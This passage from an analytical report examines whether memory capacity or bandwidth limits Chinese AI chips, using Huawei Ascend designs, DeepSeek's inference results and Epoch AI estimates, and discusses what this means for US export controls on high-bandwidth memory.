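The example follows a simple formula, which applies when the memory is full and arithmetic isn't the limit:

**tokens per second = (B / K) × (1 − W / M)**

*B* is the total bandwidth of all the chips, *K* is the size of one request's cache, *W* is the size of the weights, and *M* is the total memory.

Output rises in direct proportion to bandwidth, while added capacity brings diminishing returns. With more memory, an accelerator can process more requests at once, but each step takes longer because there is more cache to read. Output rises only because each read of the weights serves more requests, and this gain shrinks as the weights become a smaller share of the data read.

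On sixteen chips, the weights fill a third of the memory. Ten percent more bandwidth would raise output by 10 percent, while 10 percent more capacity would raise it by about 4 percent. On eight chips, the weights would fill two thirds of the memory, and 10 percent more capacity would raise output by about 17 percent. Extra capacity and extra bandwidth raise output equally when the weights fill half the memory.

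Sparse attention changes this balance. DeepSeek-V3.2 stores about 6.3 GB for a request of this length but reads only about 1.1 GB of it for each new token. The next table shows the ideal total output of sixteen 910Cs as they are, with half the bandwidth, and with half the capacity.

| Each chip has | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s | 3,725 tokens/s | about 12,000 tokens/s |
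| 128 GB and 1.6 TB/s | 1,860 tokens/s | about 6,000 tokens/s |
| 64 GB and 3.2 TB/s | 1,900 tokens/s | about 3,900 tokens/s |

For DeepSeek-V3, halving capacity reduces total output about as much as halving bandwidth, but users would notice a big difference. With half the capacity, 38 users would each get 50 tokens a second, while with half the bandwidth, 149 users would each get 12.5.

For V3.2, losing capacity is clearly worse than losing bandwidth, because a chip with less memory serves fewer users but still reads almost as much data. This is the strongest evidence for treating capacity as the harder limit, and it comes from a model DeepSeek released.

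DeepSeek's later models further weaken the case that capacity is the harder limit, because they need less memory. The same 2,048 GB could hold V4.1-Flash's main weights and the caches for nearly 15,000 requests of 131,072 tokens each. An operator would probably run short of users or computing power before filling it.

Capacity can be the harder limit for very large mixture-of-experts models with few users. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion, about 3 percent, per token. At one byte per weight, storing them all would take thirteen 910Cs, and the 8-trillion-weight model that DeepSeek reportedly plans would take 63. An operator with few users would have to buy all that memory and leave most of it idle at each decode step. With thousands of users, each step would read nearly every expert, so the operator would again need high bandwidth.

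### How Huawei divided its memory

Huawei's designs are evidence of which shortage its engineers worry about more. The 950PR and 950DT use the same processor, made of two dies that share memory, but are packaged with different memory. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, explained the choice in a September 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, saying that prefill and recommendation systems need a lot of computing power but less memory bandwidth, while decode and training need high bandwidth (Xu, 2025).

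Huawei therefore gave the 950PR, planned for the first quarter of 2026, a cheaper memory called HiBL 1.0, which runs at 1.6 TB/s. The 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, has a faster memory called HiZQ 2.0, which runs at 4 TB/s. Epoch AI interprets the plan as a way to save scarce HBM for the work where bandwidth matters most. The release dates are consistent with this, since CXMT made very little HBM at the start of the year but was already producing LPDDR in quantity.

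The 950PR has half the bandwidth of the 910C but no less capacity. If Huawei could make a 128 GB chip without HBM but couldn't match HBM's speed, then the export controls make bandwidth harder to replace than capacity.

A second clue is that Huawei lists 96 GB and 144 GB versions of the 950DT, its decode chip, both at 4 TB/s. It was willing to sell a version with a third less capacity but did not list one with less bandwidth. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Huawei may simply be using whatever stack heights its suppliers can make. Epoch AI's model has four stacks in each chip, and a shorter stack has as many data lines as a taller one, so shorter stacks can reduce capacity without reducing bandwidth.

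Its plans for the next generation also favour bandwidth. In 2025, Xu said that the Ascend 960 would double the 950's capacity and bandwidth, bringing bandwidth to 8 TB/s. By September 2026, Huawei was promising 9.6 TB/s and 288 GB for the 960DT, due in early 2027, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). This raised the bandwidth target by a fifth and left the capacity target unchanged. The chip could read its whole memory in 30 milliseconds.

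Huawei also reduced the minimum amount of data its chips fetch from memory at a time, from 512 bytes on the 910C to 128 on the 950 chips. This helps with sparse attention, which reads small, scattered entries, but makes little difference when a chip reads long continuous stretches of weights. Reading a 288-byte cache entry from V4.1-Flash would use at least 512 bytes of traffic on the 910C and as little as 384 on the 950 chips, so the same bandwidth could read up to a third more of these entries.

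The 950PR is also sold in weaker versions. Tom's Hardware and TrendForce report that the Atlas 350, a card built on it, has 112 GB and 1.4 TB/s. Both figures are exactly seven eighths of the full specification, as they would be if one of eight memory units were missing or switched off. Coverage of the card compared it with the H20 on capacity and on 4-bit arithmetic, which the H20 doesn't support. The Atlas 350 has 1.16 times the H20's capacity but only about a third of its bandwidth.

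### What the 950PR's memory is made of

Xu calls HiBL 1.0 a proprietary, low-cost type of HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to LPDDR, because in a purported photograph of the chip, what appear to be the memory modules sit too far from the processor for HBM. Epoch AI also says CXMT may have designed a custom type of memory that follows no industry standard.

Shan and Patel tested a 950PR in October 2026 and describe it as having 128 GiB of HBM. Huawei's monitoring software, which they ran on the chip, also labels the memory as HBM. But the label only shows what Huawei calls the memory and doesn't establish how it is built.

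Their measurements are mostly about delay and the layout of the chip:

- In a chain of small reads, each of which depended on the one before, a read took about 134 nanoseconds with up to 18 groups of work running at once and 182 with 56. It jumped to 391 with 64, which Shan and Patel attribute to the chip's having 56 vector cores, so that the last groups had to wait for a second round.
- When every core followed a chain through 128 MiB of memory, the delays fell into two patterns, which matched the two dies.
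- When one core read memory while another was busy, the extra delay revealed which cores share resources.

LPDDR and HBM have similar read latencies, so none of this distinguishes them. The first test also used only 16 KiB of data, which may well have stayed in the processor's cache.

Bandwidth per gigabyte is more informative. The 910C gets 25 GB/s from each gigabyte of its older HBM, the 950PR gets 12.5, and Ma and Patterson's typical LPDDR5 module gets about 3. The 950PR's memory is slow for HBM but about four times as fast as ordinary LPDDR modules of the same total size. LPDDR with far more data lines or a custom design would fit these figures, and unusually slow HBM can't be ruled out.

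If HiBL 1.0 uses LPDDR, Huawei can make 950PRs without reducing its supply of 950DTs. If it uses stacked memory of the HBM kind, both chips need the same stacking equipment, so making one leaves less for the other, and estimates that treat the 950PR as free of HBM overstate how much HBM is left.

Shan and Patel also found many versions of the 950 chips, with different numbers of cores, stack heights and cache sizes. They explain that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the full specification. NVIDIA sorts chips only by the quality of the processor, whereas Huawei also sorts the memory and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. This lets Huawei sell memory it might otherwise scrap, but not every chip a laboratory buys will have the listed bandwidth of 1.6 or 4 TB/s.

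### Do linked systems pool both?

Huawei compensates for weaker chips mainly by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs, compared with 72 accelerators in NVIDIA's NVL72. SemiAnalysis calculates that the CloudMatrix has more than 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth of an NVL72 built with Blackwell chips. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, links up to 8,192 Ascend 950DTs. The totals in the table are each chip's figures multiplied by the number of chips. Link speeds are for one direction.

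| System | Chips | Total capacity | Total bandwidth | Link speed per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 14 TB | 576 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 49 TB | 1,229 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1,180 TB | 32,768 TB/s | 1.0 TB/s |

Such a system has 1,229 TB/s of bandwidth only if each chip reads from its own memory. A 910C reads its own memory at 3.2 TB/s but can fetch data from other chips at only 0.4 TB/s. Reading a cache of 131,072 tokens therefore takes 3 milliseconds per generated token from a chip's own memory and 23 milliseconds from other chips. If chips had to rely on each other's memory, the system would pool their capacity but very little of their bandwidth.

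A mixture-of-experts model can avoid this by sending tokens to the chips that hold the experts. Each chip then reads its own weights at full speed, and only small results cross the links. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight experts per layer, so it moves about 10 MB per generated token across all its layers, while 9.2 GB of cache stays in place. Epoch AI argues that this traffic consists of many small messages, so how quickly a chip can send them matters more than the bandwidth of its links.

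Pooling more chips greatly eases the capacity limit. DeepSeek-V3's weights fill a third of the memory on sixteen 910Cs, but a single copy fills only 1.4 percent on 384. The ideal output per chip at 131,072 tokens rises from 233 to about 340 tokens a second, because nearly all the memory and bandwidth can go to users' caches. Beyond that, adding chips hardly raises the output of each one, because capacity is no longer the constraint and each chip's bandwidth and arithmetic speed limit its output.

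Spreading the model over more chips can also speed up answers, since 384 chips together could read all of V3's weights in about half a millisecond. But each layer has to wait for tokens to reach their experts and for the results to come back. Xu gives a delay of 2.1 microseconds for the links in the coming systems. Two such waits in each of 61 layers add at least a quarter of a millisecond per token, and congestion would add more. These delays limit how much a large linked system can speed up answers for one user by combining its chips' bandwidth.

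Evidence from real use is encouraging at small scale. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) examines a recording of DeepSeek-V4 decoding with requests and experts spread over sixteen 950DTs. Much of the work ran in parallel, and a separate communication engine in the 950 chips can exchange data without using their arithmetic units. The paper also reports that Huawei chips have served part of DeepSeek's own traffic since V4's release. Larger systems are also in wide use. Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 linked 910C systems by September 2026, up from about 300 a year before, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

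Scaling to 8,192 chips is much less certain. In the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send at full speed at the same time. The Atlas 950's network has levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in the full system. Epoch AI points out that the Atlas 950's 1 TB/s is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, which doesn't guarantee that a distant chip can receive it at that rate. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to check this. For decode, an operator could avoid much of the problem by running many separate copies of a model, each within one or a few racks, since the 64 950DTs in a single rack have 9.2 TB of memory.

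Linked systems also use a lot of power. According to SemiAnalysis, the CloudMatrix 384 draws 4.1 times as much power as the NVL72. This is 1.2 times as much per terabyte of memory and 1.9 times as much per unit of bandwidth, so pooling is fairly efficient for adding capacity but less so for bandwidth.

Smaller customers can pool memory as well. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes linking up to four Atlas 350 cards, for a total of 512 GB, to handle large models. Four cards have four times the capacity and bandwidth of one, so reading the full memory still takes 80 milliseconds.

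### Training

Training needs capacity more than bandwidth, but a large cluster usually has enough capacity. At the standard 16 bytes per weight, the Atlas 950's 1,180 TB of memory could hold a model with more than 70 trillion weights, not counting activations.

Huawei nevertheless presents capacity as a reason to build bigger systems. Liao Heng, chief scientist of its chip design arm HiSilicon, said in September 2026 that six or seven Chinese laboratories would try to train models with 10 to 40 trillion weights within two years. He said those sizes roughly match the memory capacity and the size of Huawei's linked systems, according to 凤凰网. *Huawei Connect 2026* (Li, 2026) reports that Huawei designed its Ascend 960 system for models of up to 10 trillion weights.

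Storing 10 to 40 trillion weights at 16 bytes each takes 160 to 640 TB, which would fit in one full Atlas 950 with room for some activations, but not in a single CloudMatrix 384. However, Liao was defending a much larger cluster of 256,000 cards. If each card had 144 GB, 640 TB would fill only about 2 percent of the cluster's memory. A laboratory would need a cluster that size to do the arithmetic for training in a reasonable time.

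Bandwidth matters less than Huawei's labels suggest. When the Shenzhen team post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, each chip's share of the weights, gradients and optimizer data was at most about 26 GB. Reading all of it once takes 8 milliseconds on the 910C, or 16 at the 950PR's speed, while each training step lasted 27 seconds. But the chips read the weights and activations repeatedly during a step, and operations such as normalization do little arithmetic per byte, so slower memory would still slow training somewhat.

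There are still good reasons to train on the 950DT. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time on decode, generating answers. In September, the 950DT systems intended for training were still in testing, while the 950PR was already on sale for inference in what Xu described as limited quantities. A laboratory that could get only 950PRs could pretrain on them, but their slow memory would make reinforcement learning slower.

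### Prefill

For prefill, the main limit is usually arithmetic speed, not memory capacity or bandwidth. At 16-bit precision, a 950PR must process about 313 tokens for each weight it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Mixture-of-experts models make this harder to reach. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts in a layer and sends each token to eight of them, so each expert processes an average of one token in 32. A batch needs about 10,000 tokens for the average expert to receive 313. At that size, the 950PR should process the experts as fast as the 950DT, since both have the same processor. At 4,000 tokens, the 950PR would take up to 2.5 times as long as the 950DT.

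Agents and long documents easily supply 10,000 tokens, and an operator can combine several shorter prompts. A company with few users might have to make them wait while a batch fills. For a large service, prefill is the best use of slow memory.

Prefill also needs less capacity than decode. Prefill chips must hold the weights and the caches of prompts they are still processing, but they can send each finished cache to a decode chip. DeepSeek-V3's cache for 131,072 tokens would take about 9 milliseconds to transfer at the 950 chips' full link speed. Xu also says that prefill doesn't necessarily need large amounts of local memory.

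### Decode and the scarce HBM stack

Decode needs both capacity and bandwidth, and each HBM stack supplies both. Each of the 910C's eight stacks holds 16 GB and delivers 400 GB/s. According to Epoch AI, each of the 950DT's four stacks holds 24 or 36 GB, depending on the version, and delivers about 1,000 GB/s.

Removing stacks from a chip therefore doesn't change how long it takes to read its full memory. A 910C with six stacks would have 96 GB of memory and 2.4 TB/s of bandwidth, and reading all of it would still take 40 milliseconds. The number of chips a country spreads its stacks over also matters little for decode. 384 stacks have the same total capacity and bandwidth on 48 chips as on 64, so they should produce about as many tokens if the links between chips are fast enough and the processors can keep up.

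A shortage of stacks cuts capacity and bandwidth by the same proportion, but only capacity has good substitutes. An operator can move paused conversations to ordinary memory, and Huawei can use HiBL 1.0 to build a chip with 128 GB, the 950PR. Matching the bandwidth of one 950DT would take two and a half 950PRs, so China would also have to make two and a half times as many processors.

Bandwidth could become the harder limit by 2028. Counting only Chinese-made HBM for Huawei, Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will ship 71 times as much memory bandwidth. For 2028, Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in usable HBM but only to 32 times in bandwidth, because NVIDIA's newer chips will get almost three times as much bandwidth from each gigabyte as Huawei's.

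## Do the savings make up for the missing HBM?

The savings only partly make up for the missing HBM. On long texts, software now lets China get many times more work from each HBM stack, and it has made chips without HBM useful. But it has done little to narrow the gap with the United States, because American companies can apply the same methods to far more memory.

### Two ways to blunt the controls

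People who say that software weakens the controls may mean that China gets more AI work from the HBM it has, or that the gap between China and the United States shrinks. If a new method doubled the output of every accelerator in the world, China would get twice as much work from the same HBM, but the ratio of Chinese to US output wouldn't change.

Whether China's total computing or its computing relative to the United States matters more depends on what the controls are for. The Bureau of Industry and Security worries that AI could help with cyberattacks and weapons development. If a fixed amount of computing is enough for such a use, getting more work from each HBM stack helps China reach that amount sooner, however much computing the United States has. If the aim is to preserve an American lead, only the ratio of US to Chinese computing matters.

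The Bureau also aims to slow Chinese chip production. Memory-saving software undermines that aim only if it lets Huawei build each chip with less HBM or none.

### Three ways software can replace HBM

A simple sum shows where a saving can act:

**total work = (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × work per chip + work from chips without HBM**

Software can let each chip do more work, reduce the number of HBM stacks a chip needs, or make a cheaper kind of memory good enough.

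Huawei has made little use of the option to put fewer stacks on each chip. The Ascend 950DT has half as many stacks as the 910C, but they are larger and faster, which explains the change without memory-saving software. The 96 GB version has a quarter less memory than the 910C. Epoch AI infers that it uses eight-layer stacks because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce those than twelve-layer ones. Compact models make the smaller version more practical, but supply seems to have driven the choice. Huawei also plans a successor with far more memory.

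Epoch AI warns that spreading the same HBM over more chips could move the bottleneck to SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the processors. NVIDIA is also considering chips with less memory. According to early reports, its Rubin Ultra would have 1 TB, but according to more recent ones, some versions may have as little as 192 GB.

Cheaper memory has made a much bigger difference. The next table converts Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production into H100 equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100s that would match its rated arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth.

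| Source of memory | Chips | Arithmetic, in H100s | Bandwidth, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory (950PR) | 750,000 | 379,000 | 358,000 |
| Stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 (910C) | 430,000 | 340,000 | 411,000 |
| Chinese HBM (950DT) | 240,000 | 121,000 | 287,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 (950DT) | 80,000 | 40,000 | 96,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 1,150,000 |

The 950PR adds about three quarters to the combined computing power of Huawei's other chips, and almost half to their combined bandwidth. If its memory turns out to be a slow kind of HBM, these gains would come partly at the expense of other chips. Some of the benefit comes from software, because a chip with slow memory is much more useful when the operator can run prefill and decode on separate machines.

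### DeepSeek's service on Ascend

The best evidence on work per chip comes from DeepSeek, which on 1 December 2026 released DeepInfer, the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash for customers on Huawei hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the accompanying figures cover two hours of normal operation, with requests averaging about 98,000 input tokens. The median wait for a first token was 277 milliseconds, and answers then arrived at about 138 tokens a second. 凤凰网 identifies the chip as the 950DT, the version with HBM.

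DeepSeek also compared Ascend with a competing product that it didn't name. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives these figures:

| Measure | Ascend | Competitor | Competitor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill per card | 26,030 tokens/s | 77,740 tokens/s | 3.0 times |
| Decode per card | 7,409 tokens/s | 17,840 tokens/s | 2.4 times |
| Median wait for a first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | 1.4 times |
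| Revenue per card and hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 2.7 times |

The competitor is probably an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which DeepInfer also supports. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion weights per token in prefill, so processing 77,740 tokens a second takes at least 1,240 trillion operations a second. That is four times what an H20 can do in 8-bit arithmetic. An H800 could just about reach that rate, but it would have to run at 63 percent of its rated speed.

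Caixin's *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元* (2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that its latency and economics on Ascend are in the world's top tier. The table supports the latency claim fairly well, but the economic claim depends on what the two cards cost, which the table omits.

Ascend does much better when measured per HBM stack, because the 950DT has four stacks and a Blackwell chip has eight. If the competitor is Blackwell, it decodes about 2,230 tokens a second per stack and the Ascend chip about 1,850, or 17 percent fewer. DeepSeek would then be getting nearly as much output from each of Huawei's scarce stacks as from each of NVIDIA's.

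The gain over older software is even larger. At 98,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3 would need about 1.75 trillion operations for each new token, most of them for attention. At the 950DT's arithmetic speed, each chip could produce at most 286 tokens a second with 16-bit numbers, or 573 with 8-bit ones. V4.1-Flash's measured speed of 7,409 tokens a second is 13 to 26 times these limits. Attention and the cache don't account for all of the difference, because V4.1-Flash also uses fewer weights per token than V3. The gain would be much smaller at short context lengths.

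This service relies heavily on caches saved in cheap storage. These caches already held 97.2 percent of the input, so the system had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request. Without them, prefill would have taken about 36 times as much computing.

The argument that software offsets much of the loss rests mainly on these results. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports DeepSeek's claim that its operations have shown Chinese chips can provide AI services at the highest standards. Zhong Xinlong, of the Chinese research institute CCID, argues in 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) that Chinese chips can take on major commercial work before they match foreign ones card for card. He adds that moving customer traffic to them could free high-end chips for developing new models.

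Zhong's second point matters for the controls because China's stock of NVIDIA chips is limited. If laboratories move serving to Ascend chips, they can use more of their best hardware for training, even if Ascend remains hard to train on.

Analysts disagree about how ready Huawei's software is for that larger role. Shan and Patel call the Ascend ecosystem mature. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind NVIDIA's and points to DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to NVIDIA. DeepInfer is good evidence that Shan and Patel are right about serving models, but it provides little evidence about training.

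Other Chinese companies may not see the same gains. Zhong notes that DeepSeek hasn't released all the parts of its service that store caches across machines, coordinate prefill with decode and balance the load. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which lack DeepSeek's optimizations, have costs several times higher, according to extracts from a leaked record of the meeting published in 界面新闻's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but if he is roughly right, DeepSeek's results overstate what China as a whole gets from its HBM.

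### Signs that computing power is still short

At the same meeting, Liang said that a lack of computing power stops DeepSeek from scaling up its models. It also limits how many experiments its researchers can run. TechNews's *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達* (2026) reports his estimate that DeepSeek's available computing power supports models of only about ten billion parameters. He presumably meant parameters used per token, since V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion in total.

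Liang also said that Chinese AI trails American AI by 6 to 18 months, mainly for lack of computing power (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). He was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to stress that shortage. Still, he heads the company best known for saving memory, and he evidently didn't think the savings had solved the problem.

His remarks are mostly about research and training. The evidence on DeepSeek's service is less direct. When V4 came out in April, TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) predicted that V4-Pro would become cheaper and its throughput would rise once large Ascend 950 systems shipped in the second half of the year. So TrendForce expected more hardware to bring an improvement that software hadn't yet delivered.

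DeepSeek's prices have moved both ways since then. In May it made a 75 percent discount on V4 permanent. By the end of June it had announced surcharges that brought V4-Pro to $1.77 per million output tokens during busy hours, according to Jiang (2026), in *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*. DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) says this doubled the usual rate and compares it to how electricity markets manage demand.

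That fits a shortage of chips at busy times. It could also be a way to earn more, since Liang had told investors that doubling the price would hardly reduce use and nearly double revenue.

Hardware prices are clearer evidence of scarcity. *China's AI Chip Price Surge* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) reports that by September 2026 sellers were quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months earlier. It attributes the increase to the HBM shortage and to grey-market memory priced at several times the international level. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which the 950DT would match the bandwidth per dollar of NVIDIA's B300. At $37,000, it provides only about half as much.

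The premium for HBM is now so high that slower memory can compete on price per unit of bandwidth. At the 950PR's January price of about 80,000 yuan, the two and a half chips needed to match one 950DT's bandwidth would cost about 200,000 yuan. They would be cheaper than the 950DT as long as a 950PR cost less than 100,000 yuan.

Yet high prices don't show that the savings have failed, because software that gets more paid work from a chip also raises what buyers will pay for it. At 117.9 yuan an hour, a 950DT running continuously at full load would earn back 250,000 yuan in 88 days. That figure excludes electricity, servers, networking and idle time, but even at 30 percent of that revenue, the card would pay for itself within the ten months that Liang considers reasonable. A company earning that much would probably buy more cards if it could get them. It could also afford smuggled HBM, so better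 software makes smuggling more profitable.

### Epoch AI's comparison with NVIDIA

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's 2026 supply of usable HBM is 73 times what Huawei gets from Chinese factories. Usable HBM is what remains after losses in making the stacks and packaging them with processors. For Huawei, Epoch AI extends the wafer-based model behind its 2026 chip counts to 2028, with Huawei's share of CXMT's output falling from 75 to 65 percent. It then calculates how many chips the memory can supply and multiplies that number by each chip's arithmetic speed or bandwidth.

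Epoch AI assumes that NVIDIA gets 52 percent of world HBM production in 2026 and 44 percent afterwards. The gap in total bandwidth is the gap in HBM multiplied by the difference in bandwidth per gigabyte, and the gap in arithmetic works the same way. The table gives Epoch AI's results, plus a row that counts all the memory in Huawei's expected 2026 production.

| NVIDIA's lead over Huawei | HBM | Bandwidth | Arithmetic |
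|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 73 times | 71 times | nearly 200 times |
| 2026, all sources of memory | about 20 times | about 18 times | about 26 times |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 11 times | 32 times | about 100 times |

The figure of 73 is based on what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory. It greatly overstates the gap in actual 2026 production, because most of Huawei's output comes from the stockpile, smuggling and non-HBM chips. Of these sources, only non-HBM memory seems able to grow reliably.

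The estimate for Chinese HBM is very uncertain. Two assumptions, that the wafer figures are year-end rates and that a wafer takes five months to become a finished accelerator, together cut the estimate of Huawei's 2026 output by three quarters. *High-Bandwidth Memory*, a February 2026 AI Frontiers commentary by Grunewald and Akula, put Chinese output for the year at about 7 million stacks. If 70 percent end up in working chips, that leaves 4.9 million, about five times as many as Epoch AI's 240,000 Ascend 950DTs would use. Grunewald and Akula call their estimate highly uncertain, and later reports of poor yields at CXMT support Epoch AI's lower figure.

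The uncertainty for 2028 is largely about NVIDIA. Epoch AI assumes the Rubin Ultra will have 256 GB of memory and 31 TB/s of bandwidth, but considers 22 to 41 TB/s plausible. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, NVIDIA's output is more than 20 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM.

The comparison also covers only two companies, so it leaves out Google and AMD on the US side and Cambricon and other designers on the Chinese side. It counts H200s sold to China as part of NVIDIA's output, although Chinese laboratories would use them.

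The model measures chips by their specifications, so it doesn't include software savings. V4.1-Flash's cache is 79 times smaller than V3's, but that doesn't cancel a 73-fold shortage of HBM, because chips also have to store and read weights, do arithmetic and exchange data, and most of that work remains when the cache shrinks. NVIDIA's customers can also shrink their caches.

### Do the gains help both sides equally?

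Anyone can use what DeepSeek publishes. DeepInfer has a permissive licence and runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips as well as Huawei's Ascend. Epoch AI notes that methods that reduce bandwidth needs would ease NVIDIA's constraints as well as Huawei's.

But NVIDIA's customers include Chinese companies. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how to run the model on NVIDIA's China-market H20s, which remain widely deployed. Such work benefits Chinese operators even though it improves American hardware.

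Those who expect the savings to favour China reply that the savings help most where bandwidth is scarcest. This argument depends on each chip's ridge point, the number of operations per byte read at which arithmetic replaces bandwidth as the limit on speed. As long as bandwidth limits two chips, halving the data they read doubles the speed of both. A chip benefits more than its rival only if it can keep getting faster after the rival has reached its arithmetic limit.

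NVIDIA has the advantage by that measure. In 4-bit arithmetic, the ridge point is about 1,690 operations per byte for NVIDIA's B300, compared with 1,250 for Huawei's 950PR and 500 for its 950DT. As software reduces the amount of data to read, arithmetic speed therefore limits Huawei's chips before it limits NVIDIA's. If bandwidth no longer mattered at all, NVIDIA's lead in 2028 over Huawei chips that use Chinese HBM would be about 100 times instead of 32.

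Those ratios come from specifications, and real services may never reach them. In DeepSeek's own comparison, the competitor led by 3.0 times in prefill. If that competitor was a B300, its specifications would have given it a 6.75-times lead in 4-bit arithmetic. But these figures provide no evidence that bandwidth savings favour Huawei's HBM chips over NVIDIA's.

Huawei gains more than NVIDIA from methods that make chips without HBM useful. Without those methods, Huawei would have no usable memory for many of its processors, while NVIDIA can put HBM on its main chips anyway. NVIDIA also sells a chip with slower memory, the RTX Pro 6000, which matches the arithmetic speed and bandwidth of Huawei's 950PR. Epoch AI wouldn't be surprised if American laboratories used it for prefill. It would be an economical addition for those laboratories, whereas the 950PR makes up half of Huawei's production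 for the year.

China may also share more software methods than it gets back, because American companies can study DeepSeek's methods in detail, while the leading American laboratories keep most of theirs private. If those laboratories already had similar savings, DeepSeek's work has helped China catch up, but if they didn't, it has helped them too.

### Does growing use absorb the savings?

Memory savings free up chips only if people don't use the savings for longer texts, more reasoning and more agents. DeepSeek's average of 98,000 input tokens per request suggests that much of this growth in use has already happened. The high share of cached input is also consistent with this, since agents repeatedly resend their history.

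At 890 bytes per token, a 98,000-token request has a cache of about 88 MB. V3's cache would reach that size after only about 1,250 tokens, so a user who went from short questions of that length to 98,000-token requests would need as much cache capacity as before. The figures published with DeepInfer don't include request lengths from before the savings, so it's unclear how typical that user is.

Liang's remark about prices suggests the opposite. If doubling the price barely reduces use, cutting it shouldn't increase use much either, so a cheaper service would leave chips free. But he was describing how existing customers respond to price. Smaller caches can also create new demand by making it practical to offer million-token contexts and long-running agents.

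Even if demand uses up all the memory saved, the savings still weaken the controls by letting China do more AI work with the same HBM. Long-running agents can do more than short chats, and some of the uses that worry the Bureau depend on those abilities. But the savings may not narrow the gap with the United States, because American users are also moving to longer contexts and agents.

### What this means for the export rule

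Most proposals to tighten the rule aim at the number of stacks China can obtain. Grunewald and Akula want the United States to:

- press the Netherlands to stop servicing ASML's chipmaking machines in China;
- restrict equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins memory layers directly and will probably be needed for future HBM;
- put CXMT on the Entity List, and pressure Japan to follow;
- warn manufacturers about orders for HBM in packages that make it easy to remove;
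- reward whistleblowers and raise the Bureau's budget by 60 percent, to $303 million;
- announce future controls with as little notice as possible, to prevent another stockpile.

Memory-saving software makes these measures more consequential. If each stack does ten times as much work, China loses ten times as much work for each stack it fails to get. The proposals on packaged memory look more urgent now than when Grunewald and Akula made them, because analysts believed at the time that smuggling by this route had stopped.

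Only some of the measures would affect chips without HBM. Restrictions on hybrid bonding wouldn't affect the 950PR if its memory resembles LPDDR. Putting CXMT on the Entity List could affect such chips, because the company also makes ordinary memory, but it would disrupt a world market that is already short of memory.

Paul Triolo, a technology policy adviser at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, doubts that tighter controls are worthwhile. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, he argues that they have sped up Chinese substitution, taken sales from American toolmakers and led Beijing to restrict rare earths that American weapons need. He also argues that fixed technical limits quickly become outdated. His example is the October 2022 rule, which treated 16-nanometre logic chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometre chips.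 He suggests regular updates and a sliding scale based on performance.

CXMT's expansion and the 950PR fit his point about substitution, but they don't show that substitution has made up for what China lost. A company that starts production with perhaps a fifth of its chips usable is replacing imports at great expense, and nobody knows how fast CXMT would have moved without the controls.

Grunewald and Akula also want limits that change over time, based on the best products China can mass-produce. If CXMT learns to mass-produce HBM3E, that principle could justify letting China buy older foreign HBM. Triolo might support the same policy because he is concerned about American sales. But software makes such limits harder to set. On long texts, DeepSeek now gets far more work from a given amount of memory than it did with V3, so an older HBM stack is more useful to China than its specifications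 suggest.

The existing threshold of 2 GB/s per square millimetre has a related weakness. A foreign supplier could provide the 950PR's 1.6 TB/s without exceeding it if the memory covered at least 800 square millimetres in total, although other rules restrict sales to Huawei itself. This weakness mattered little when slow memory seemed useful only for prefill, but V4.1-Flash needs so little data per token that slow memory may be good enough for decode too.

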